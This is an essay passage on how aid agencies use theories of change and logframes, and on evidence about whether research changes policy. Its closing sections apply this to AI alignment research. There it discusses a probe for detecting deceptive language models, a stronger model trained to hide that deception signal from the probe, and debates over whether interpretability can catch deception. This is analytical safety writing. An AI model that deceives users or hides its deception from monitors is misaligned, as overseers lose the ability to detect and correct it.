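DFID commissioned an early survey of theory of change users from an independent consultant. For *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people at nine donor agencies, seven international charities, and nine research and training bodies. Interviewees valued discussing a theory of change at least as much as the resulting document, because the discussion made people state beliefs they had taken for granted and let colleagues challenge them. Many saw nothing new in this, because they thought the original logframe method had called for the same analysis before it was reduced to a contractual exercise.

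Vogel's interviewees felt strongly that donors should not make theories of change compulsory, because people would then write them only to comply. Donors made them compulsory anyway, and the FCDO's current rules require one. Vogel found her organisations through an email survey, recommendations and volunteers, so most of them had probably chosen to work this way. Her review is good evidence of what willing users liked, but it can't show how people behave when a funder requires a theory of change. Unread documents are also still a problem. *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024), a collection of essays by nearly 30 evaluators, includes one titled "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change".

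People also disagreed about what a theory of change was. Vogel quotes the evaluator Rick Davies, who defined it as a description of the events expected to lead to an outcome, which would fit any results chain. Patricia Rogers, another evaluator Vogel quotes, meant all the beliefs about people and institutions packed into a programme. Danielle Stein and Craig Valters reviewed the literature in the same year and found a similar range of meanings. Some organisations wanted a precise planning tool, much like a longer version of the logframe's assumptions column. Others meant an informal way of thinking about a project, or an ongoing, politically aware inquiry into how a society changes.

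Any comparison with logframes should specify whether the theory of change was used as a planning tool or as a political inquiry. Someone using it as a planning tool for a hand-pump project would add a page about fees and spare parts. Someone using it as a political inquiry would ask which families control the land near each pump, and would keep asking as the project went on. If the first planner's project did no better than an ordinary one, we would learn almost nothing about the second planner's approach.

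### Theories with the assumptions left out

*Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reviews 62 papers published between 1999 and 2013 whose authors said they had used a theory of change. Forty-eight of the papers came from the United States or Britain, so the review is only partly about aid. Forty-nine of the 62 described how a team had developed its theory, 49 described using it in an evaluation, and 18 described using it to design the programme.

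Forty-four of the papers presented their theory of change. Of these, 40 gave the long-term goal and 33 gave the steps towards it, but only seven gave any assumptions, which most definitions treat as central to the method. The logframe has a small advantage here, because an empty assumptions column is easy to spot, whereas a diagram of boxes and arrows looks complete without any assumptions.

Few evaluators used the theory of change to explain what had happened. Four papers identified a point where the theory had failed, and three reported unexpected consequences. Only two described using it to choose indicators for monitoring a programme while it was running, which surprised Breuer and colleagues, since aid agencies promote the method for that purpose. In one of the better examples, researchers in Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda used a theory of change to find out what was keeping medicines from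 community health workers, then compared which of the necessary conditions each country had met.

These figures cover only what teams reported in their papers. A team might argue about its assumptions for a week and then cut them to fit a journal's word limit. Breuer and colleagues did not contact the teams, so their impression that many theories were superficial could be too harsh.

Evaluations of vaccination programmes have much the same gaps. A later review covered 92 impact evaluations from 11 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Of these, 18 used a theory of change, and only 19 stated any assumptions behind the programme. Thirteen of the 18 evaluations with a theory of change (72%) measured something between the activity and the vaccination rate, such as what mothers knew about vaccines, compared with 27 of the other 74 (36%). The theories may have affected what evaluators looked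 for, or careful researchers may be more likely both to draw a theory and to measure the intermediate steps. The difference is in the quality of the evaluations, and it doesn't show whether using a theory of change led to more children being vaccinated.

### Whether the missing ingredient is theory

Some defenders think most theories of change disappoint because they contain no theory. In a blog post for 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, an economist argues that planners write down assumptions and stop there. The economist defines a theory as an explanation that has survived repeated tests and can predict what will happen somewhere new. "Adults will come to literacy classes" is an assumption. To predict whether they will come, a planner needs to know how much time the classes would take and what the adults could gain. The planner also needs to know whether local employers want more workers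 who can read, in order to predict whether graduates will earn more.

The author was helping to evaluate a television soap opera meant to discourage violent extremism. It had good and bad characters, and its makers expected viewers to imitate the good ones. The research team looked for a theory that would predict this and found that social learning theory, from psychology, predicts that viewers imitate both. They suggested changing the story to show mostly the behaviour the makers wanted to encourage. This is one of the few documented cases in which work on a theory led to a specific proposal, although it is unclear from the post whether the producers accepted it.

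Another of the post's examples is farmer field schools, which teach small farmers better methods in the hope that they will teach their neighbours. The author asks why a farmer would give away an advantage to competitors. A systematic review by 3ie found that the schools helped those who attended but found no evidence that they helped the neighbours. This fits the economist's prediction, but also the simpler explanation that the methods are hard to learn second-hand. In a large market, a farmer would lose little by sharing them, because one neighbour's bigger harvest would barely affect the price. So someone still has to check a theory against its rivals.

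Cieslik and Leeuwis, in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, also complain that planners ignore social science and rely mostly on hunches and on randomised trials of similar programmes. A trial can show that a programme worked without showing that it worked in the way its planners believed. For example, families might use new hand pumps because their neighbours look down on anyone who still drinks from the pond, while the planners credit the shorter walk. Fewer families would then use the pumps in a district where nobody cared what the neighbours thought.

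Cieslik and Leeuwis conclude that trials do little to build theory, while the 3ie post relies on trials to improve it. Much of this disagreement depends on what researchers measure. A trial that records only who drinks pump water can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could begin to separate them if they also recorded the length of each family's walk and what people said about their neighbours, and repeated this in several districts.

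### Four offices of The Asia Foundation

The most detailed study of how staff used theories of change looked at The Asia Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit with offices in 18 Asian countries. In *Theories of Change in International Development*, Valters (2014) brought together research on the Foundation's projects in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, which included village mediation, conflict management, local government and community policing. Researchers from a London School of Economics programme generally spent three months in each country, and Valters spent six months with the Foundation in Sri Lanka. He then interviewed staff in all four offices again, spoke to DFID officials, and took part in workshops where staff and researchers debated the findings.

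The Foundation's theories began as if-then statements. In one from the Philippines, it predicted that if it supported communities' own efforts to improve relations with the security forces, violent incidents would become rarer and less severe, because better relations would prevent tensions and incidents that come from poor communication. Unlike many logframes, this states a cause that someone can check. The project could do a lot of good if most incidents start with a misunderstanding at a checkpoint, but better communication may not stop the violence if soldiers and villagers are fighting over land. In form, though, the statement is the same kind of chain as the logframe's vertical logic.

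Valters found that staff used their theories to communicate, to learn and to account for themselves to donors, and that these uses conflicted. To explain a programme to outsiders, they needed a clear and confident story. A few people in each office usually wrote it, with little involvement from the government, partner organisations or the people the programme was for. In Nepal, claims without strong evidence passed from the document to programme staff and then to the village mediators, who began repeating them. An evaluator who later interviewed those mediators could easily have mistaken the repeated claims for independent evidence.

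Having to account to donors pushed the theories of change towards what the donors already believed. DFID wanted to improve relations between states and their citizens, so the Foundation justified every programme under its DFID grant partly as a way to do this. In Sri Lanka, it had little evidence that mediating disputes between neighbours improved those relations. In Nepal, field reports of unforeseen changes, as well as donor pressure, encouraged staff to make broader claims.

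To learn, staff had to be willing to find out they were wrong, which is easier in private. A programme director in Manila said he might have three versions of a theory in one day, and that the exercise worked because "we never have to publish it". Other offices revisited their theories mainly when DFID required it. A manager in Nepal said donors used the theory to see whether a programme was justifiable, and that he knew of no particular tool for checking later whether the theory was right. Tom Parks, a former regional director, said some of the forces that drove change in these countries were ones "we simply can't write down". A published theory could therefore omit the most important causes of change.

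Valters concluded that a theory of change can make room for reflection, but that the reflection may be illusory, because people can draw the diagram, feel that they have questioned their assumptions, and carry on as before. Most of the staff he quotes were still glad to have the method. Silas Everett, who ran the Cambodia office, said that when a group of young people asked for money to campaign online against illegal logging, he asked them deeper questions than he would have before. Parks said he had seen the process discredit bad theories. These are good signs that people thought differently, but Valters does not say what Everett decided, and he names no programme that the Foundation dropped or redesigned because its theory had failed.

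He mostly blamed the relationship between donors and the organisations they fund. That is plausible, since the office with the most privacy seemed to learn the most. But the logframe's defenders make much the same excuse for their tool, and critics who reject it for logframes should also reject it for theories of change.

### A compass for advocates

A year later, *Theories of Change* (Valters, 2015) proposed four principles: focus on the process, put learning first, let local people lead, and treat the theory as a compass rather than a map. Valters suggested that field staff keep diaries of changes around them and that programmes keep every old version of a theory. He also wanted donors to hold programmes accountable for how much they learned. A hand-pump manager who is required to report lessons will certainly report some, so a donor would need to ask what the team did differently because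 of them. The principles draw on research and a workshop, but nobody has tested whether programmes that follow them get better results.

The same paper describes a DFID programme in Nigeria that aimed to make state governments more accountable to citizens. The programme went through at least a dozen working versions of its logframe. So a logframe can change often when the funder allows it, and some of the benefit people credit to theories of change may come from being allowed to revise them.

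The theory of change worked much like a compass in a five-year advocacy programme led by Hivos, a Dutch charity, with two partners. *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change* (Ho, van Wessel and Tamas, 2020) draws on the programme's documents and interviews with 13 advocates and managers. Hivos's global office wrote a general theory of change, which partners in each country then adapted. Some partners found the original incomprehensible or unworkable, but the adapted versions helped partners divide up the work. In one country, each of five partners took responsibility for one or two of the routes in the diagram.

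The theory of change was much less useful from day to day. The advocates said their work depended on chance meetings, on trust, and on knowing what a particular official cared about. When an opportunity came up, they checked whether the theory of change gave them a strong reason to say no, rather than using it to decide what to do next. Their contacts often determined whether they succeeded, but the theory of change left those contacts out because "nobody wants to share their networks".

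van Wessel, Ho and Tamas (2025), in *Theory of Change in Multi-country Advocacy Programmes*, reached similar conclusions about how such theories work at country level. The theory guided and coordinated local organisations but had limited relevance to their strategy, and it failed to recognise the local assets on which results depended. They add that it can either support or undermine local control of the work, depending on how people use it. Since the same three researchers wrote both studies, the second is weak confirmation of the first.

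This evidence shows a modest effect on decisions, since advocates turned down distracting invitations that didn't fit their theory of change. Nobody can say whether those invitations would have been useful. The interviewees also agreed that a good theory of change should be simple, which conflicts with the detailed causal accounts that Cartwright and colleagues recommend. Both may be right for their own purpose, because an advocate may have only an afternoon for this work, while a planner who wants to predict whether a clinic visit will happen has months to list what could prevent it.

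### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have compared outcomes for people in similar programmes with and without a theory of change. The closest evidence concerns broader measures of how well projects were planned or monitored.

Corral and McCarthy (2017), in *Organizational Efficiency or Bureaucratic Quagmire*, studied loans from the Inter-American Development Bank. Before approving a project, the bank scored its "project logic" with 26 yes-or-no questions about the causes of the problem, the evidence for the proposed solution, the links from inputs to impact, and the quality of the indicators. Projects with higher scores stayed closer to schedule and budget and spent more of the loan, but these measures don't show whether a project helped anyone. The questions also mix the contents of a theory of change with those of a logframe, so the result supports careful planning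 in general. The bank office that checked the scores also supported the study.

Raimondo (2016), in *What Difference Does Good Monitoring & Evaluation Make to World Bank Project Performance?*, used a larger set of records, covering about 1,300 World Bank projects assessed between 2008 and 2014. The study matched projects with good monitoring and evaluation to similar projects where it was poor. The well-monitored projects scored 0.13 to 0.40 points higher on a six-point scale of success, depending on who rated them. The Center for Global Development reports that the link holds across all the Bank's major programme areas. But a project with good records can prove its successes more easily, so its rating could rise even if its results were no better. Corral and McCarthy, who did not use success ratings, found that monitoring scores made little difference.

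Using a theory of change to judge a programme doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White examined evaluations of lobbying and advocacy that used theories of change. According to BetterEvaluation's *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations*, they found that evaluators had not dealt with predictable sources of bias and that many had not assessed how far the programme had contributed to the changes.

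Comparing existing projects that have a theory of change with those that don't would tell a researcher little, because the agencies and managers who write good theories differ from the rest. Suppose theories of change have no effect. Of 100 hand-pump projects, 50 have a strong manager and succeed 70% of the time, and 50 have a weak manager and succeed 40% of the time. Strong managers write a theory of change for 40 of their projects, and weak managers for ten of theirs. The projects with a theory will then succeed 64% of the time and the others 46%, a difference due entirely to the managers.

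The bias could also run against theories of change. At a workshop in 2014, some Asia Foundation staff suggested using logframes where the route to change was clear and theories of change where they expected to adapt. An agency that followed this advice would use theories of change for its hardest projects, which would make the method look less effective than it was. Comparing DFID's projects before and after 2010 would not help much either, because the department's results agenda was becoming more influential in the same years.

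Defenders can fairly reply that donors made logframes compulsory without a test of this kind. They can also cite *Minding the Gap* (2023), a World Bank working paper that used machine learning to find what best predicted a project's contribution to development. The strongest predictor was how far the project had been adapted to the country. A theory of change is supposed to encourage thinking about local context, although the paper does not show that writing one makes projects better adapted.

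### What a fair test would need

An agency with a large rural water budget could run a proper test. Every project would keep its logframe, since most donors will insist on one, and a lottery would decide which teams also wrote a theory of change. The other teams would need the same number of days and outside help for a different kind of planning, such as extra visits to villages. Otherwise the test might only show that spending more time planning is useful.

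Because "theory of change" can mean many things, the agency would have to define the term in advance and have outsiders grade each theory. They could use a checklist like the one in *Appendix 3 ToC Examples*, published by the British government, which covers missing links, unstated assumptions, and whether the theory describes the particular programme or a generic one. If the projects then did no better, the grades would help show whether the theories were poor or whether even good ones made no difference.

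Surveyors who did not know which teams had written a theory of change would measure results the same way everywhere. They could record the share of families drinking safe water, using laboratory tests for contaminants such as arsenic, and ask villagers an open question about what else had changed. The agency should not rely on its own ratings of success, because *Minding the Gap* found that donors' ratings give limited information about what projects contribute. It also found that the largest errors occur in big projects where institutions are weak.

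The number of projects would be a serious obstacle. If the share of families drinking safe water typically varies by 20 percentage points from one project to another (one standard deviation), then a test with an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63 projects in each group

That is 126 projects, or about $50 million of work at $400,000 each, though the agency would have spent most of that money anyway. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about 500 projects. The test would also need many more projects if teams didn't follow their lottery assignments. Suppose a third of the teams assigned a theory of change never open it, and a third of the others work one out informally. A real ten-point benefit would then appear as a difference of about three points, and the test would need nine times as many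 projects.

Valters's findings suggest adding a second lottery, which could let half the teams in each group revise their targets without asking permission. If theories of change help only where staff are free to act on them, a test in which every logframe is frozen would show no benefit. With the second lottery, the agency could separate the effect of the theory from that of the freedom. To detect a ten-point difference between what a theory adds with that freedom and what it adds without it, the agency would again need about 500 projects, so several donors would probably have to take part.

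This design suits pump programmes better than advocacy programmes, which share no common result to measure. But a smaller test could at least show whether theories of change affect decisions. A donor could tell every team on the same day that arsenic had been found in a neighbouring district, for example, and record how many weeks each team took to change its plan.

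## The linear model of research uptake in development

An agency that ran such a test would hope that other donors acted on the result. Funders of development research have often pictured this influence as another results chain, in which researchers produce a finding and communicate it, officials take it up, and a better policy improves people's lives. This is the linear model of research uptake, where uptake means the use of research findings by those who make policy or run programmes.

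Suppose a funder gives a university $200,000 to study arsenic in the hand-pump district, and the researchers find that boreholes deeper than 100 metres give safe water. They publish a paper and brief the water ministry. The ministry changes its drilling standard, contractors drill deeper, and fewer people drink poisoned water. In a logframe, the paper and the briefing would be outputs, the new standard an outcome, and better health the impact.

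Young (2005), in *Bridging Research and Policy*, identified three assumptions behind this picture: that influence runs only from research to policy, that researchers and officials form two separate communities, and that knowledge comes as a set of specific findings. Davies and Nutley (2015) criticised a similar picture that starts with an official, who has a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the answer to a decision.

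The model suited funders who had to justify their budgets. In a 2004 briefing, ODI, the think tank where Young worked, said donors were spending over $2 billion a year on development research and asked whether this was value for money. A chain that ends in better policies lets a research funder justify its spending in the same form as an agency that pays for pumps. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, promised in its 2000–2005 strategy to support the "production, dissemination and application" of research, which was meant to lead to new policies and technologies and so improve people's lives.

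The early steps are also easy to count. A funder can report how many people downloaded the arsenic paper, how many official documents cite it, and how many briefings the researchers gave. But 5,000 downloads could all come from students, and the figures would leave out a phone call to the engineer who writes the drilling standard. A citation is closer to a decision than a download is, though an official may add it after deciding.

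### Seven meanings of "use"

Carol Weiss thought that researchers expected the wrong kind of influence. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) sets out seven ways research and policy can connect. The table applies them to the arsenic study.

| Meaning of "use" | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | The finding makes a new kind of well possible, so engineers develop it |
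| Problem-solving | The ministry needs a minimum depth for its drilling standard and takes the figure from the study |
| Interactive | Officials talk to researchers, drillers, doctors and villagers for years, and the study is one source among many |
| Political | A minister who already wanted to end the pump programme uses the study as ammunition |
| Tactical | Officials tell angry villagers that research is under way, and so put off a decision |
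| Enlightenment | Over ten years officials come to see safe water as more than water without germs, though few could name a study |
| Part of the wider culture | Public worry about pollution leads to both the study and the new policy |

The linear model describes the first two. Citation counts can mislead a funder about the others, because the minister looking for support has every reason to cite a study that did not affect the decision, and officials who have slowly changed how they see the problem may cite nothing.

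Weiss had argued in 1977 that officials use research mainly to "orient themselves to problems". Conaway, who recommended that article to fellow educators, thinks this use is probably far more common than direct use. It may also be safer. Weiss warned that most social research is fragile and bound to its time and place. If so, a ministry that rewrote its drilling rules after every new paper would often get them wrong.

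However, the idea of enlightenment means that when no policy changes, researchers can always say their ideas are still spreading, and a funder who accepts this will never learn that a programme failed. Poor research can also change how officials see a problem. To test the claim, a funder could interview officials before and after the research about what they think causes the problem, and also interview officials elsewhere who had not come across the research.

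### Vets, herders and a law that did not change

ODI's Research and Policy in Development programme, which Young directed, set out to explain why some ideas spread and others disappear. Its framework has three overlapping parts: the political context, the evidence, and the links between researchers and officials. Outside influences, such as donors' demands, surround these parts. ODI used the framework to analyse 50 short case studies and several longer ones.

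Young's case from Kenya shows why he gave so much weight to politics. A law taken almost unchanged from Britain made it illegal for anyone but a vet to treat other people's animals. After budget cuts in the early 1980s, government vets had little money to reach herders in the dry north, so charities trained local people to treat livestock. Over 20 years the charities built up good evidence that this worked, but they shared it mostly with each other. A senior official, Dr Kajume, heard about a workshop by accident, and his director sent him to close it down. He listened to the herders and field staff there, changed his mind, and persuaded the director to let the projects continue.

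Meanwhile the government had stopped hiring new vets, so graduates depended on private practice and saw the village workers as competitors. In January 1998 the Kenya Veterinary Board published a letter in the national press threatening legal action against anyone involved. The government brought the two sides together and commissioned a study from a team that both trusted. They agreed on a draft law, but the vets' professional bodies change their leaders every year, and the new leaders blocked it. The village services were still illegal in 2005.

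A defender of the linear model could blame poor communication for the lack of legal change in the early years, when little of the evidence reached the government, but not after 1998, when officials had a credible study and vets' incomes were at stake. The village services had spread across much of northern Kenya anyway. A results chain that counted only changes in the law would show no success, although herders were getting help with their animals.

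Another of ODI's cases had the opposite result. In 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund adopted Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers, a new approach to aid for poor countries. Both institutions were under pressure after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the failure of their earlier programmes in Africa, and campaigners were calling for debt relief. Academic research had already helped to turn attention towards poverty, often indirectly. The two institutions found the studies they had commissioned especially credible. Uganda had written a similar plan, which showed the idea could work. The people involved also knew each other well, and one said that no player was "more than two handshakes away" from any other.

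ODI drew practical advice from such cases, including getting to know officials early and keeping some money back for unexpected opportunities. The framework is less useful for prediction, because it lists factors without weighting them. An analyst can explain any success or failure in hindsight by pointing to politics, evidence or contacts. ODI also admitted that the favourable conditions "are rarely met in practice" and that researchers can do little about the political ones.

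### Carden's cases

Fred Carden, who led evaluation at IDRC, studied what became of research that IDRC had funded. *Making the Most of Research* (Carden 2005) covers the first 22 cases, and his book on the study, *Knowledge to policy* (IDRC 2009), covers 23. He distinguished three kinds of influence: building people's capacity to do and use research, bringing new ideas into the debate, and changing policies or laws.

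Carden sorted the cases by how much officials wanted the research. At one extreme, the Senegalese government asked a research team to help write its poverty strategy, so the team hardly needed to promote its findings. Governments in the middle cared about the problem but lacked money or anyone responsible for acting on it. In Bangladesh, researchers dealt with this by training staff at the statistics bureau and the planning commission to use their methods. At the other extreme, officials had different priorities and no interested group was pressing them to change.

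Seven projects started with a strong research agenda but no interest from government, and none stayed in that position. By the end, officials wanted the research in two cases. In two others, they took the issue seriously but had no system for acting on it. In another two, they were uninterested or opposed. The seventh project, on farmland in Lebanon, won local interest but none from the national government.

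Two of these seven studied mining in Peru. In one, researchers examined how copper mines affected water supplies. They built relationships with officials and residents, publicised their evidence, and influenced both the government and the industry. In the other, researchers found that mining at high altitude harmed the health of miners and their families. The health ministry was not receptive, because most people believed that the body adapts to altitude. Budget cuts then closed the government institute that could have supported a new policy.

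Carden concluded that there are no "best practices" for influencing policy, because the conditions interact and keep changing. He also found that relationships were critical, including a researcher's reputation for good and timely work. In most cases where a government clearly wanted the research, the government was under economic pressure. Several governments needed a poverty strategy to qualify for donor money, and the researchers had the data for it.

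IDRC chose the cases from projects that its staff believed had influenced policy. Carden acknowledged this and explained that he wanted to understand influence, not to measure how often IDRC achieved it. But the choice weakens his conclusions about causes. If good relationships were just as common among the projects that staff did not nominate, they may not explain the successes. To find out, a researcher would need to study the failures too, or run an experiment.

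### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's national association of municipalities. The first tested whether officials care about research at all. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and about three quarters changed their estimates when they saw the result.

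The officials valued large studies more than small ones, but by less than the difference in size justified. A study from Colombia was about 11 times the size of one from Jamaica, so by the standard rules of statistics it should have had about 11 times the influence relative to an official's earlier belief, but it had less than twice as much. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that matched their existing beliefs.

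The second experiment tested the whole chain up to adoption, using reminder letters to taxpayers, which several trials had shown to increase payment. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on the evidence; 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them.

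In the group without invitations, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. Of every 100 mayors invited, about 38 came, so about four municipalities sent reminders that would not otherwise have done so. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

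This is the best evidence for the linear model because mayors were invited at random, so the result can't be explained by keener mayors who would have sent the letters anyway. It does not show that the research findings persuaded them, because the session also told mayors that such letters existed and gave them a template. The researchers admit that a recommendation without the findings might have worked as well. They also could not measure whether taxpayers in these municipalities paid more, so the evidence for the last link, from letters to tax payments, comes from the earlier trials.

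### What American cities kept

Telling officials about research may matter less if they helped to produce it. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team helped American cities test small changes to letters, emails and other messages meant to get people to, for example, pay a fine on time or apply to join the police. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up all 73 randomised trials that met its criteria, run by 67 departments in 30 cities between 2015 and 2019.

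The conditions strongly favored uptake. City staff had helped design the messages, which were cheap and had already passed legal and political checks. The staff received a short report and a presentation, and 14 of the 15 who later mentioned the results remembered them correctly. Yet the cities adopted the tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

The strength of the evidence made little difference overall. Cities adopted 30% of the messages with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the rest. What mattered was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. The published percentages imply these counts:

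| | Significant benefit | No significant benefit | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent a version of the message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted | 6 of 52 (12%) |

Where a department already sent a letter every year, staff mostly kept the improved wording if it had worked. Where the trial had introduced a new letter, they almost always stopped sending it, even in two cases where the benefit exceeded 20 percentage points. The numbers in the top row are small, but the gap between the rows is far too large to be chance. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, government workers and others to predict this gap. The average prediction was 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

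DellaVigna and colleagues blame the gap on organisational inertia. A yearly letter already has someone whose job is to send it, while a new one needs someone to send it, a date and a manager who cares about it. The cost of postage does not explain the gap, which was about the same for emails and other online messages. Nor do differences in how well cities are run, because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city. When the researchers asked city officials what would help most, the officials put priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

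The same trials give some evidence on programmes that promote the use of research. What Works Cities, which the Behavioural Insights Team's office supported, certifies cities as well managed and "data-driven". Certified cities adopted 30% of their tested messages and the others 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The collaboration did have some wider effects. After 22% of the trials, staff said that they had used similar wording elsewhere or that the city had run further trials of its own. This was more common after trials with a significant benefit, as Weiss might have expected, but these reports depend on what staff chose to mention.

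### When the chain holds

In both Brazil and the United States, good evidence for a cheap new routine usually led to no action. Information did change policy in some Brazilian municipalities, but most of those that could have changed did not. About 68% would not have sent reminders without the session. Attending it raised the share that sent them by 10.3 points, so it changed policy in roughly 15% of the municipalities that could have changed. American cities did worse. They already knew their results but kept only one of the 23 new messages that had shown a significant benefit.

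Existing routines may have helped in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session was far more persuasive in municipalities that already sent letters and only had to improve the wording. They caution that another model fits about as well. They also cite a study by Kremer and others of 41 innovations funded by USAID, from solar power to cooking stoves. About a quarter of these reached more than a million people, and those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely. Cost may explain part of that difference, because building a new network is expensive.

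So the linear model works best when one person can make the decision, the change costs little, nobody powerful loses by it, and staff already do something similar. A new minimum depth in a drilling standard that the ministry updates every year might meet these conditions. A law that lets villagers compete with vets does not, and more briefings would probably not have changed the outcome in Kenya. Neither experiment tested a policy like that law, and Hjort and colleagues say their result may not carry over to policies that are expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

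Companies may not be much better than governments at adopting changes that tested well. DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that firms that test changes to their own websites also fail to adopt some of the successful ones, because someone still has to decide to adopt them. They know of no complete set of company records that would settle the question. AI developers could have the same problem.

### Which study gets the credit

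Even when research changes a policy, a funder can rarely say which study was responsible. The session for Brazilian mayors drew on six studies published over about 20 years. Inviting mayors at random can show what the session achieved, but not how much each study contributed.

Suppose a mayor will act only if at least three sound studies agree, and all six do. The mayor would still have acted if any one study had been missing, so no single study made the difference, but would have done nothing if none of the studies had existed. If each of the six funders claimed all four extra municipalities per 100 invitations, together they would report 24, whereas they would report none if each claimed only what would not have happened without its study.

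Carden thought that a research funder should not try to measure its own impact, because by the time people's lives improve, its contribution can't be separated from everything else. In Vietnam, where IDRC had funded economic research, decisions were made so secretively that he could not confidently trace them to particular projects. He also objected on principle, because local people do the work of changing a policy and have to live with the results. IDRC therefore looked for influence on the researchers and officials it worked with directly. This avoids inflated claims, but it does not show whether those people went on to do any good.

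A well-known success from Tanzania shows how much a short account can leave out. ODI's briefing reports that household disease surveys informed health reforms that contributed to a fall of more than 40% in infant mortality in two districts between 2000 and 2003. This wording is careful, but a reader could easily credit the surveys with the whole fall. Carden's paper describes a similar project, in which IDRC helped Tanzanian districts plan their health services. The project slowed after the pilot phase because bodies in the health sector did not coordinate. Carden observed that a project can be both a success and a failure, depending on when someone looks and from what point of view.

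Funders can still learn about their influence without dividing up the credit. If the arsenic researchers have time to brief only 20 of 40 district water offices in the first year, the funder could choose the 20 by lottery and compare drilling standards a year later. That would show whether the briefings improve drilling standards, but not whether the study was credible. The funder could also follow the example of DellaVigna and colleagues and check what happened to every project it paid for, including those that nobody remembers as a success. They needed a year and about four exchanges with each department to find out what had happened to 73 trials.

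## Alignment research drawn as a chain from paper to safer systems

DellaVigna and colleagues could ask each American city whether it still sent the letter it had tested. A funder of AI alignment research would find it harder to follow up its grants because, beyond adoption, it hopes for AI systems that do what people intend and, through them, a lower risk of catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of powerful AI.

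That hope has the form of a results chain, so it may have the same faults. The funder may combine several uncertain steps into one, assume that somebody will use the product, or leave out harmful side effects. No published work appears to have applied the critiques of aid planning to alignment research, so the parallels here are inferences.

### The links and who controls them

Suppose a university team builds a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it handles a text. The team wants the probe to flag answers in which the model is deceiving its user. The route from the team's paper to a safer world has at least five links:

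| Link | What has to be true | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| From the laboratory to current models | The small models in the experiments resemble the ones people use | The researchers, if a developer gives them access to its model's internals |
| From current models to stronger ones | Stronger models still give off the same signal, and their training has not taught them to hide it | Mainly the developers who design and train those models |
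| From a working method to adoption | The probe is cheap, raises few false alarms and fits the developer's existing systems | The developer's engineers and managers |
| From adoption to safer deployed systems | Staff act on the alarms, and the developer does not use the extra safety as a reason to give the model riskier work | The developer and its customers |
| From safer systems to a lower risk of catastrophe | Deceptive models are a likely cause of catastrophe, other developers also guard against them, and the research has not sped up dangerous AI | Competing developers and governments |

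The researchers control only the first link, and they may need a developer's help even with that. If the five links were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 33% chance. But the links are connected. A stronger model that could hide deception from the probe would break the second link, and also the fourth if the developer had already installed the probe.

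Adding more techniques helps less if they all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques share ways of failing. To keep the analysis focused, it sets aside the people and organisations around the technology, who control most of the last three links.

The order of the links can also mislead. A developer may adopt a method years before anyone knows whether it will work on stronger models, as happened with training from human feedback.

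### Nineteen arguments for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, instead of judging it only by its answers. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), by Neel Nanda, then at the AI company Anthropic, lists 19 ways this research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In some, a developer checks a finished model for deception before releasing it. In others, researchers find a deceptive model and use it to convince sceptics, or regulators write better rules because they have tools for auditing models.

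Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and called it scattered. In a later comment on the post, he preferred to keep several such arguments in mind rather than reason backwards from a single "specific and fragile theory of change". But extra routes help only if they are separate. If researchers have a 30% chance of getting tools that work on large models, and all 19 routes need such tools, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 30%.

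Some routes to safer systems require less of interpretability research than others. Nanda thought that finding signs of deception would be much easier than fully auditing a model. Members of a small discussion group he ran scored each argument for interpretability out of ten, and their favourite was that it would speed up other alignment research. Most of the chain would then depend on that other research, which would still have to work on stronger models and which developers would still have to be persuaded to use.

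The group's most interesting dispute was about a causal step. Nanda wanted to use interpretability to inspect a model after training, and doubted that the tools would keep working if developers trained the model to satisfy them. Others thought that using the tools during training could steer a model away from deception before it became good at deceiving people. In this dispute people examined an assumption, although the list has no place to record assumptions or costs. In 2023 the organiser of a workshop for AI researchers went further by running a session to help people think through what their interpretability work was for, as described in *Impact stories for model internals*.

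### A critique and its replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded a French AI safety centre, attacked most of Nanda's arguments in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). His main target was the claim that interpretability would catch deceptive models. Researchers had worked out how GPT-2, a small early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence, but he could not see how this would help detect deception. He cited Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who had divided progress in interpretability into eight levels. By Segerie's account the field had reached level two, and only levels seven and eight offered any way to counter deception. USAID staff would have used the term "jamming" for linking level-two work directly to catching deceptive models.

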